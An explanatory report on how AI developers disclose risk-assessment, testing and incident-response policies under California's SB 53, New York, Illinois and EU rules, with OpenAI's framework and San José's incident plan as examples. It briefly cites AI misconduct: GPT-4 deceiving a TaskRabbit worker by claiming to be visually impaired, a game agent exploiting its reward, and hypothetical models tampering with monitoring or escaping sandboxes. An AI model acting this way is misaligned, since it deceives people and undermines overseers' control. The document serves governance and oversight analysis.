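# Public disclosure of AI risk assessments, ethical testing and incident-reporting policies

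## What is disclosed, by whom and to whom

Companies that develop AI write documents describing how they assess their systems' risks, how they test the systems, and what they do when one fails or behaves unexpectedly. Public disclosure means making these documents available to anyone. A company that does not publish a document may still show it to a government office or a few outside experts. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish some of these documents and send others to the state in confidence. New York, Illinois and the European Union have their own rules.

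### Three kinds of document

A risk-assessment policy names the dangers a company looks for and the point at which it will act on them. OpenAI, for instance, has committed not to release a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat until the company has sufficiently minimised the risk. A testing policy sets out what a company tests and when, typically during training, before release and after release. An incident-response and reporting policy covers what a company does after something goes wrong. For example, a developer might cut off access to a faulty model, look for the cause, and notify the authorities within 15 days, the limit SB 53 sets for what it calls critical safety incidents.

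The OpenAI clause and the usual timetable for tests both appear in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Developers tend to combine the three subjects in a safety framework, a standing policy on how the company identifies, measures and limits severe risks. SB 53 calls this document a "frontier AI framework" and requires it to cover the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors and the response to incidents.

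Writers use other terms loosely. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 measures against AI risk from 13 guidance documents and found that even common terms such as "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) referred to different activities carried out by different people. Its own classification separates incident response, which contains the harm and restores safe operation, from incident reporting, which passes on what happened so that others can act on it.

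"Ethical testing" often means testing whether a system harms people, for example by discriminating against them. In METR's comparison of twelve companies' safety frameworks, only those of Cohere and NVIDIA cover discrimination, while most of the others concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. The phrase can also refer to how the tests themselves are conducted. *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a person through TaskRabbit to get past a puzzle meant to block bots. When asked whether it was a bot, the model answered that it was a human with impaired vision. A policy on the conduct of tests would settle whether testers may involve a stranger in this way.

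### Policies and records, publication and confidential reports

A policy states what a company will do. The record covers what it did and what happened: test results, the reasons for releasing a model, and incident reports. Someone who reads only the policy can judge whether the plan is sensible but cannot tell whether the company followed it. Without a policy written beforehand, a reader of the results cannot tell whether the company chose its tests or its passing mark after seeing how the model performed.

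SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which sets out their policy. Each time they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments for that model and their results. Developers may include this report in a system card, their published account of a model's tests, limits and safeguards.

A document may be public or confidential whether it states a policy or records what happened. Under SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and those reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, Cal OES is to publish an annual summary with the names removed. Developers may also redact passages from the documents they publish to protect trade secrets or security.

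An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish risk assessments of the models they use internally. Late amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries to Cal OES, a change that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes as a response to opponents' concerns. Developers still have to report on the same risk, but to far fewer readers. Much of the argument over disclosure is similarly between people who agree that a company should report to someone outside it but disagree about whether the report should be public.

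*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven choices that lawmakers face when they design a reporting system. They include who submits reports and who receives them, whether reporters stay anonymous, and whether an event must have caused harm before anyone has to report it. The paper draws the seven choices from a literature review, then examines nine cases from safety-critical industries.

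### Incidents, near misses, malfunctions and unforeseen behaviour

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI system failures, includes a case in which a social media platform translated a user's "good morning" as "attack them", which led to the user's arrest (McGregor, 2020, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*). The case clearly meets the definition of an incident that Perset and Aranda (2024) wrote for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human or other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment.

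If an officer who knew the language had spotted the mistranslation before anyone made an arrest, the event would have been a near miss, one in which the same fault could have caused the same harm but did not. Perset and Aranda count near misses as "AI hazards", a separate category for events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The mistranslation was also a malfunction, because the system failed at the task its makers built it for. Unforeseen behaviour can also occur when a system works as designed. Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, once trained a system to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The boat drove in circles inside a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, because the power-ups that kept reappearing there were worth more than winning the race. The system maximised its score as designed, but in a way Amodei had not foreseen.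 This was harmless in a video game, but the same gap between instruction and intention could do damage in a system that controls machinery or money. Some writers use "malfunction" more broadly, to cover both kinds of event. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, following an international scientific report, applies it to any unintended harm from a model that people are using as intended, including false answers, bias and loss of control.

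"Incident" also has no settled definition. McGregor explains that in aviation, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if the fire burns them. An aviation incident is therefore close to what the OECD would class as a hazard. The AI Incident Database accepts cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025). Because definitions differ, two collections can report different totals for the same year without either being wrong. Whether a law that requires reports of "incidents" covers near misses likewise depends on its definition.

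### From voluntary documents to law

Aviation was also the model for some early proposals. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and Marina Jirotka of Oxford University argued that robots should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, so that investigators could find out why a robot had caused an accident. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) later presented a draft open standard for the device, intended for near misses as well as accidents.

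Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, focused on the organisations that make these machines. They listed ten sets of ethical principles for robots and AI, seven of them from 2017 alone, and saw little evidence that anyone was applying them. They argued that an organisation claiming to be ethical should show how. It could publish its code of conduct, the membership of its ethics board and, ideally, case studies of its ethical risk assessments, perhaps in an annual transparency report. The case studies matter most here because they would have disclosed part of the organisation's record as well as its policy. The proposal was a non-binding starting point for discussion.

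Developers of large models now commonly issue a model card, a document describing a new model, when they release it. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs system cards. Model cards vary widely in depth between developers, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that this can create a false impression that some models are inherently safer than others.

The AI Incident Database collects reports of AI failures from sources outside the companies that develop the systems. When McGregor presented it in 2020, it held more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press. McGregor argued that developers kept repeating one another's mistakes because nobody had collected them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) identifies it as one of two prominent, actively maintained incident databases. Both rely mainly on news and trade media, so they are unlikely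 to include failures that never become public. Only the developer, or someone the developer reports to, can disclose those failures.

Companies began to publish safety frameworks in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in the policy archive AGORA, separates publication from confidential reporting. The signatories promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They were to share more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments. The commitments carried no penalty for breaking them. Four more companies signed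 later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published policy, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had none ten months after the deadline.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements. California first tried to require much more than disclosure. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols before training, to be able to shut a model down, and to hire outside auditors. It would also have prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and that it could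 give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how the state should proceed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, favoured requirements to publish information, along with outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm after release. It summed up this approach as "trust but verify" and endorsed no particular bill.

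Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept much of this in a reduced form. It applies to frontier developers, which train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and puts heavier duties on large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. Before passing the bill, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office presented it as a way to build public trust without holding back innovation.

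SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and large developers must follow their own frameworks. It does not set a level of safety that models must reach. Otherwise, the law depends on what readers do with the information. The public can read the frameworks and transparency reports, while information about incidents and risks from in-house use goes to state officials.

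## What a published policy on risk assessment and ethical testing contains

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten subjects, all about catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user. The list does not include tests for discrimination or for harm to individual users.

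### The ten subjects

Suppose a company wants to know whether its next model could help someone build a biological weapon. Its framework must describe the threshold at which the company would consider the model dangerous and how the company tests whether the model has reached that threshold. The framework must also describe how the company would respond to the result with mitigations, such as filtering certain answers or releasing the model only to vetted customers. Finally, it must explain how the company reviews the test results and mitigations before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house.

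The policy also covers any use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, describes outside assessment as optional under the final text of SB 53, with developers required only to disclose whether it took place.

The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under governance, the company must describe how it makes sure that staff carry out the framework. Under internal use, it must cover risks from models it runs for its own purposes, including the risk that a model evades the controls meant to supervise it.

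A developer must explain how its framework incorporates national and international standards and the industry's accepted best practices. It must also explain what would cause it to revise the framework, and when it considers a model changed enough to need a new transparency report. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. The last required subject is how the developer responds to critical safety incidents.

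SB 53 asks only how the developer "approaches" each subject, so two companies could comply with very different levels of caution.

### Transparency reports, coverage and penalties

All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

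Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state to what extent outside evaluators took part and what else they did to follow the framework. Because the law requires summaries, a company can probably report that a model stayed below a threshold without publishing the test questions or how many attempts the model had.

The law's computing threshold includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The revenue threshold includes affiliated companies' revenue, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company is still subject to the heavier duties.

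A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document or does not follow its own framework. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Only the state Attorney General can sue. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Smaller developers are also legally required to publish a transparency report, but they do not face this penalty if they fail to do so.

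Requiring a company to follow its own framework makes its voluntary promises enforceable. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague, because vague promises are hard to break.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois copied California's ten subjects almost word for word. The European Union's AI Act instead places broad duties on developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet them.

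| Law | Who must publish | What | How much is public | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; framework from large ones only | Safety framework, transparency reports | Both documents, with redactions | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Same documents, with the framework "in detail" | Same as California; the regulator may require more | 1 January 2027 |
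| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same thresholds as California | Same documents, plus a yearly outside audit | Same as California, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories whose models exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations or that the EU's AI Office designates | Safety framework, model reports | Summaries or redacted versions | Duties under the Act since August 2025 |

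New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm alert). The amendment cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The bill as introduced required outside auditors, but lawmakers later removed that requirement (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

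One difference from California's wording remains. In the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, a framework "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" each subject. A framework that is adequate in California might not be detailed enough for New York, although no court has yet compared the two phrases. The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can consider further publication requirements, including for information about past incidents, so New York could require more disclosure without passing another law.

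Illinois went further on verification. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026, making the state the first to require outside audits of these developers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, auditors will see unredacted versions of the documents that the public sees in redacted form. The developer must post a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

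Under an earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor does not have to judge whether the model is safe or the thresholds are sensible, so a developer that carefully follows a weak framework could pass. The same text requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which would make developers easier to compare.

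EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than American rules do. Their computing threshold is a tenth as high. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three notable models exceeded the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and about fifteen more fell between the two thresholds. The Code of Practice adds societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. It also requires outside evaluation, except when a model is similar to one already considered safe or when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

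Lawyers disagree about how consistent the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The first description fits published documents better, because a developer can write one framework for all three states. The laws differ more on audits, starting dates and reporting deadlines. John Bailey, who compares the three laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology.

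### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a counterpart. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in early December 2026, describes three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

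If the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress has shown interest in stricter rules, but Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that favours light regulation.

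That administration has also opposed the state laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the White House's March 2026 legislative recommendations called for a federal law to override them. Some economists share the concern about separate state rules. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), Patrick McLaughlin compares them to the tolls that once slowed shipping on the Rhine. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a federal statute could either extend the duty to publish nationwide or remove it from California.

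### OpenAI's framework as a specimen

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's official framework under SB 53. It also serves as the public summary of a separate safety and security framework under the EU Code. It runs to about twenty pages and covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

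Three of the four categories have a table of three tiers of increasing model capability. In cyber offence, a Tier 1 model offers about as much help as public sources do, or material technical help with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model gives small organisations a substantial boost, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

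The loss-of-control tiers are based on a model's skill and its ability to escape detection. At Tier 1, a model deceives only in narrow situations where testers prompt it to. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

Harmful manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI considers its approach too new to set them, and argues that monitoring after release may deal with influence campaigns better than testing beforehand. The CBRN table has a smaller gap. Tiers 2 and 3 define biological and chemical dangers but set no threshold for nuclear or radiological ones, although SB 53 covers both. The company's explanation is that researchers cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

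#### The rule for accepting remaining risk

Before releasing a model, the company runs tests that stand in for the real danger, with performance levels set in advance. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached a new tier. Because a high score does not prove that it has, the company also considers evidence such as attacks by human experts and outside evaluations, then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

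OpenAI then estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If that risk is too high, the company does not release the model unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". If the risk is acceptable, the company may release the model and must document why, including the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

This is a sensible order of steps, but the framework never defines an acceptable level. Readers can learn how OpenAI makes the decision but can't predict it, because the framework does not list the safeguards that a Tier 2 model needs or state whether the company could ever release a Tier 3 model.

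OpenAI has a second document, its Preparedness Framework, for practices that go beyond legal requirements. SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as that document. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore be harder to enforce, although the ban on misleading statements would still apply to it.

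#### What an outsider can check

Under the CBRN table, a model reaches Tier 2 if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with what novices could have done without the model but with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

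Some of this is specific enough to check. The 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, and keeping it fixed prevents the standard from slipping, as it could if each new model were compared only with the last. An outside laboratory could recruit people with some training in biology, give half of them the model and the other half 2021 tools, and compare their performance on a harmless task that needs similar skills. If OpenAI published its own trial, readers could check whether it used the 2021 baseline.

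The laboratory still could not tell whether the model had reached Tier 2, because the definition gives no figure for "meaningful". If 15 per cent of the people with the model succeeded, against 10 per cent of those without it, one reader could call the difference trivial and another a 50 per cent increase. A "basic" background might mean a school chemistry course or a university degree. The laboratory would also be testing the public model, whose safeguards may block the relevant answers, while the tier describes what the model is capable of. OpenAI fixes performance levels in advance that would settle some of these questions, but the framework does not include them, so an outsider cannot confirm that they stayed the same after the results came in.

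Publishing a complete list of test questions on biological weapons could help an attacker, and developers could train models to pass known questions. These reasons for withholding detail apply only weakly to the pass mark, the number of participants and the definition of a novice.

#### A vague clause rewritten

SB 53's item on third parties produces one of the loosest passages in the document. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which "may include" independent evaluators. The company could release every future model without consulting any and still comply with this clause. A checkable version, with figures chosen only for illustration, might read:

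> Before we release a model that has reached Tier 2 in any category, or for which we cannot rule out Tier 2, at least one evaluator in which we have no financial interest will test it for at least 20 working days. The evaluator will have access to a version without safeguards. On the day of release we will publish the evaluator's name, the dates of the tests and its conclusions, and we will mark any passage we have removed.

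Anyone could compare this clause with the system card on the day of release, and the Attorney General could treat a missing evaluation as a violation. The company would lose flexibility when a qualified evaluator is unavailable or when the new model differs only slightly from one that outsiders have already tested. The clause could make exceptions for both cases, as the EU Code does, provided that the company has to announce when it uses one.

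OpenAI already makes precise commitments on some other matters, such as assessing the framework at least every 12 months and publishing material changes within 30 days. Those commitments follow deadlines in SB 53, which suggests that companies write checkable clauses more readily when the law sets a specific deadline.

### What a policy on ethical testing would add

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk counts only harm from a single incident. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would probably not meet the definition, however many it injured, and a model that rejected job applicants because of their ethnicity probably would not either. Developers may well test for both problems, and may report the results in system cards, but the state laws do not require a policy on either.

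#### Discrimination

A simple test for discrimination is to change only one detail and see whether the model's answers differ. For example, testers give the model the same CV under a man's name and under a woman's, and repeat this many times. Another method compares outcomes across groups. Suppose a hiring model accepts 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 38 of 100 from group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.76. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York City requires employers to publish ratios of this kind for some hiring tools.

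The same model could pass a test that compares error rates. Suppose that 50 of the 100 applicants in group A and 30 of the 100 in group B are qualified, and that in both groups the model accepts 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 20 per cent of unqualified ones. It then accepts 40 + 10 = 50 people from group A and 24 + 14 = 38 from group B. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but its selection rates fail the 0.8 rule because 38/50 is 0.76. When the share of qualified applicants differs between groups, a model that is better than chance cannot equalise both error rates and selection rates.

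A useful policy would name the groups to compare, the measure and the pass mark before testing, and state what the company does with a model that fails. If the policy says only that the company will "test for bias", the company can choose whichever measure makes the model look better after testing.

#### Harm to users

Tests for harm to users often rely on simulated conversations. A tester or a second model might play a teenager who mentions self-harm late in a long exchange, and reviewers would count how often the tested model encouraged self-harm or failed to suggest help. The policy should specify which kinds of user the company simulates and how long the conversations last, because a model's behavior may worsen as a conversation continues. It should also give the failure rate that would delay a release.

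The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly by Representative Daniel Didech, would require large chatbot providers to publish and follow a child protection plan. The separate audit law that Illinois enacted does not include this requirement.

#### Who is consulted

A policy on ethical testing would state which experts, users and affected groups the company consults, at what stage, and whether it publishes their objections. Consultation is unlikely to change much once the company has fixed a release date. OpenAI's framework lists academics, independent specialists, industry bodies, governments and unspecified "other stakeholders" as sources of advice. It does not mention users or the groups most exposed to a system's mistakes. Experts on weapons, for example, may not know how a benefits system treats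 disabled claimants.

#### Tests that may touch outsiders

The person GPT-4 deceived in the TaskRabbit test had not agreed to take part. University researchers normally need approval from an ethics board before they experiment on people, and a company could adopt similar rules for tests of its models. By default, the model would run in a closed environment with imitation websites and paid actors who know about the test. If a test needed the real internet, someone outside the testing team would have to approve it, and a named person would monitor it and be able to stop it. The company would also commit to telling people afterwards if the test had affected them.

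SB 53 does not require rules of this kind. The closest passage in OpenAI's framework states that models run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with outgoing connections restricted by default. The security chapter presents this as a protection against insider threats. It could also protect people outside the company, but the framework does not explain when staff may lift the restriction or what they owe to anyone affected by a test.

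#### What the frontier laws leave out

The laws of California, New York and Illinois do not require a published policy on discrimination, harm to individual users, consultation with affected groups or the protection of outsiders during tests. The first two omissions follow from the definition of catastrophic risk. The other two are less inevitable, since a law about catastrophes could still require consultation or set rules for testing. The EU covers some of these subjects by including fundamental rights, but only for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

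A practical defence of the narrow scope is that whether a model discriminates depends heavily on how it is used, and the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a customer is screening tenants with it. The customer is often better placed to test for discrimination, and anti-discrimination law may already apply to the customer.

### Canada's published assessments

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies to systems that federal departments use to make or support administrative decisions, such as those on visa applications. Before a department starts using one, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results.

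The assessment is a standard questionnaire. It asks why the department wants to automate the decision, what data the system uses and how the decision could affect people's rights, health and economic interests. It also asks whom the department has consulted and what it has done about data quality, privacy and fairness. The answers produce a score, which strong safeguards can reduce, and this places the system at one of four levels. The levels range from I, for decisions with little or no impact and brief, reversible effects, to IV, for decisions with very high impact and irreversible effects.

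Each level carries set obligations. At Levels III and IV, for instance, a human must make the final decision. The directive also requires departments to test their data for unintended bias before using a system. OpenAI's framework also has tiers, but the company wrote them itself and does not attach specific safeguards to each. In Canada the government sets the questions, the scoring and the consequences, so a reader can compare two departments' answers question by question.

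The weakness is that each department answers questions about its own project, and readers of the published form cannot easily tell whether the answers are accurate. The form would also need changes before a developer such as OpenAI could use it, because many of the questions concern a particular decision about a particular group of people. SB 53 already requires developers to list a model's intended uses in the transparency report. A legislature that wanted to add ethical testing could require answers to Canadian-style questions for each listed use, and leave other uses to the organisations that adopt them.

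## What an incident-response and reporting policy contains

When an AI system fails, its developer has to respond to the problem and report it to others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, distinguished the two tasks in slides for a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). The slides describe response as work in real time with the people affected, and reporting as a formal notice that typically goes one way, from a company to an authority. The Forum also warned governments not to assume that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond.

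### The stages of a response

Plans for AI incidents use stages taken from computer security. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, follows a NIST guide to security incidents. Before an incident, the agency appoints a response team, keeps the team's contact details on paper in case its computers fail, and rehearses with a simulated incident at least once a year. The template covers systems that an agency's staff and contractors use, so it suits a city that buys AI better than a company that trains it. A developer still has to go through the same stages.

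#### Detection

Incidents now come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits, according to *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary by the non-profit The Future Society of a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. San José's template lets staff, contractors, residents and outside organisations report problems by email. It lists six kinds of event that must be reported to the head of the response team: falling accuracy, suspected bias, a failure of human oversight, a system that stops working, suspected harm to someone's livelihood, and the discovery that a public AI model has trained on the agency's confidential data.

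A developer whose models act on their own needs more than emailed reports, because a model can take thousands of actions that no person watches. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspicious ones. The classifier checks for attempts to break out of a testing environment and for unexpected access to the internet. When it flags an action, it stops that action from running, ends the task and alerts a human.

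A usable policy would state which systems the monitors cover, how much of the activity they read, and how soon a person must look at an alert. A promise to "monitor for misuse" is too vague to check, whereas an outsider with access to the logs could check a promise that someone will review every alert within four hours.

#### Triage

Triage means deciding how serious an event is and who should deal with it. In San José's template, the head of the response team decides whether to declare an incident, then places it at one of three levels. A low-risk incident is a minor error, such as an occasional wrong recommendation from a normally accurate system. A medium-risk incident involves frequent errors or gaps in human oversight, but the system affects only less critical parts of life, such as recreation. A high-risk incident clearly threatens someone's civil rights, healthcare or employment. The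 group managing a high-risk incident includes the agency's executives and elected officials.

Under the template, the team should lean towards finding harm whenever there is a plausible argument for it, and even a small expense or inconvenience counts as harm. The template sets no time limit for the decision, so an agency that adopts it would need to add one. The agency might give the head of the team 24 hours to decide and treat any event as high-risk until then.

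A developer would also need a different scale from San José's. A model that tampers with its own monitoring during a test would score low on San José's scale because it affects nobody's healthcare or job, but it could be the developer's most important event of the year. Nobody whose product launch depends on the classification of such an event should be the one to classify it.

#### Containment

Containment limits the damage while the cause is still unknown. The method depends on how much harm the system is doing, how badly people need the service, and whether the method would destroy evidence. For a model already on the market, a developer can block one type of request, restrict access, go back to an earlier version or withdraw the model. The developer has none of these options for copies of a model whose weights it has published.

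The policy should name someone who may switch a system off at any hour without asking permission. San José's template does not do this. Under the template, the team isolates the faulty components during containment but pauses the affected system only in the next stage, when it also looks for the cause, which is late if the system is still making decisions about people.

#### Investigation of cause

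San José's template calls for a "detailed forensic analysis" and a written record of the root cause. Its evidence log lists who handled each item, when, and where they stored it, with a signature each time the item changes hands. For a language model, the essential evidence is the model's exact version, its instructions, the tools it could use and the full transcript of what it did. Investigators need the original records because the same instructions may not produce the same behaviour again.

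Often no single organisation holds all the information about an incident. The developer knows how the model works, while the customer who built a product on it sees the effects. The Future Society reports that confidentiality clauses in contracts between the two typically stop them from seeing each other's data, which lets each plausibly blame the other. A developer can remove this obstacle in advance by including terms for sharing incident data in its contracts.

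#### Notification

The Frontier Model Forum advises against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. But the people affected by an incident may need to act before anyone understands its cause. San José's template therefore has the team send one notice when it confirms the incident and another once it has contained the problem and has an initial explanation. SB 53 similarly lets a developer amend its report if it learns more after filing.

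Under the template, the team consults lawyers and public-affairs staff before communicating outside the organization. It may then release the general character of an incident but should be careful with details of any weakness that someone exploited. The template does not require anyone to tell the people whom the system harmed. A fuller policy would set separate deadlines for telling those people, the authorities and the public, and would state whether each period starts when the event happens, when a monitor flags it or when a manager confirms it.

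#### Correction and published lessons

San José requires a team to test and approve a repaired system before it goes back into use. Staff then review whether a missing rule or a broken one allowed the incident, whether everyone who needed to know was told in time, and what to change. The resulting plan gives each task an owner and a due date. A developer could also put the repaired model in the same situation many times and count how often it makes the same mistake.

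Under the template, the lessons go to "relevant stakeholders", who might be only the agency's own staff. A developer that wanted others to learn from its mistakes would have to promise to publish the lessons, for instance within 30 days of the repair and with each redaction marked.

### What a report should contain

SB 53 requires very little in an incident report. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. This is enough for an official to open a file, but too little to help another developer avoid the same failure. The EU's Code of Practice calls for more, including the chain of events, the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, and any related near misses.

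A report that served both purposes would need these fields:

- when the event began and ended, and when and how the developer discovered it;
- the model, its version, and whether it was in testing, internal use or public use;
- the instructions and tools the model had, and what it did with them;
- who suffered harm, how serious it was, and who has been told;
- for a near miss, what stopped the harm;
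- the cause, with a note of how certain the investigators are;
- what the developer has changed, and how it tested the change;
- earlier events of the same kind, including those too small to report.

The field recording what stopped the harm is easy to leave out. It shows whether a safeguard worked as intended, which is reassuring, or the harm was avoided by luck, in which case the next event of the same kind may do damage.

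### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* sets out seven choices that describe any reporting system. The right-hand column of the table applies them to SB 53.

| Choice | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Some of each: yearly summaries for learning, penalties for failing to report |
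| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outside parties, companies, employees, governments | Developers and members of the public, to Cal OES |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, and theft of or tampering with model weights |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly harm |
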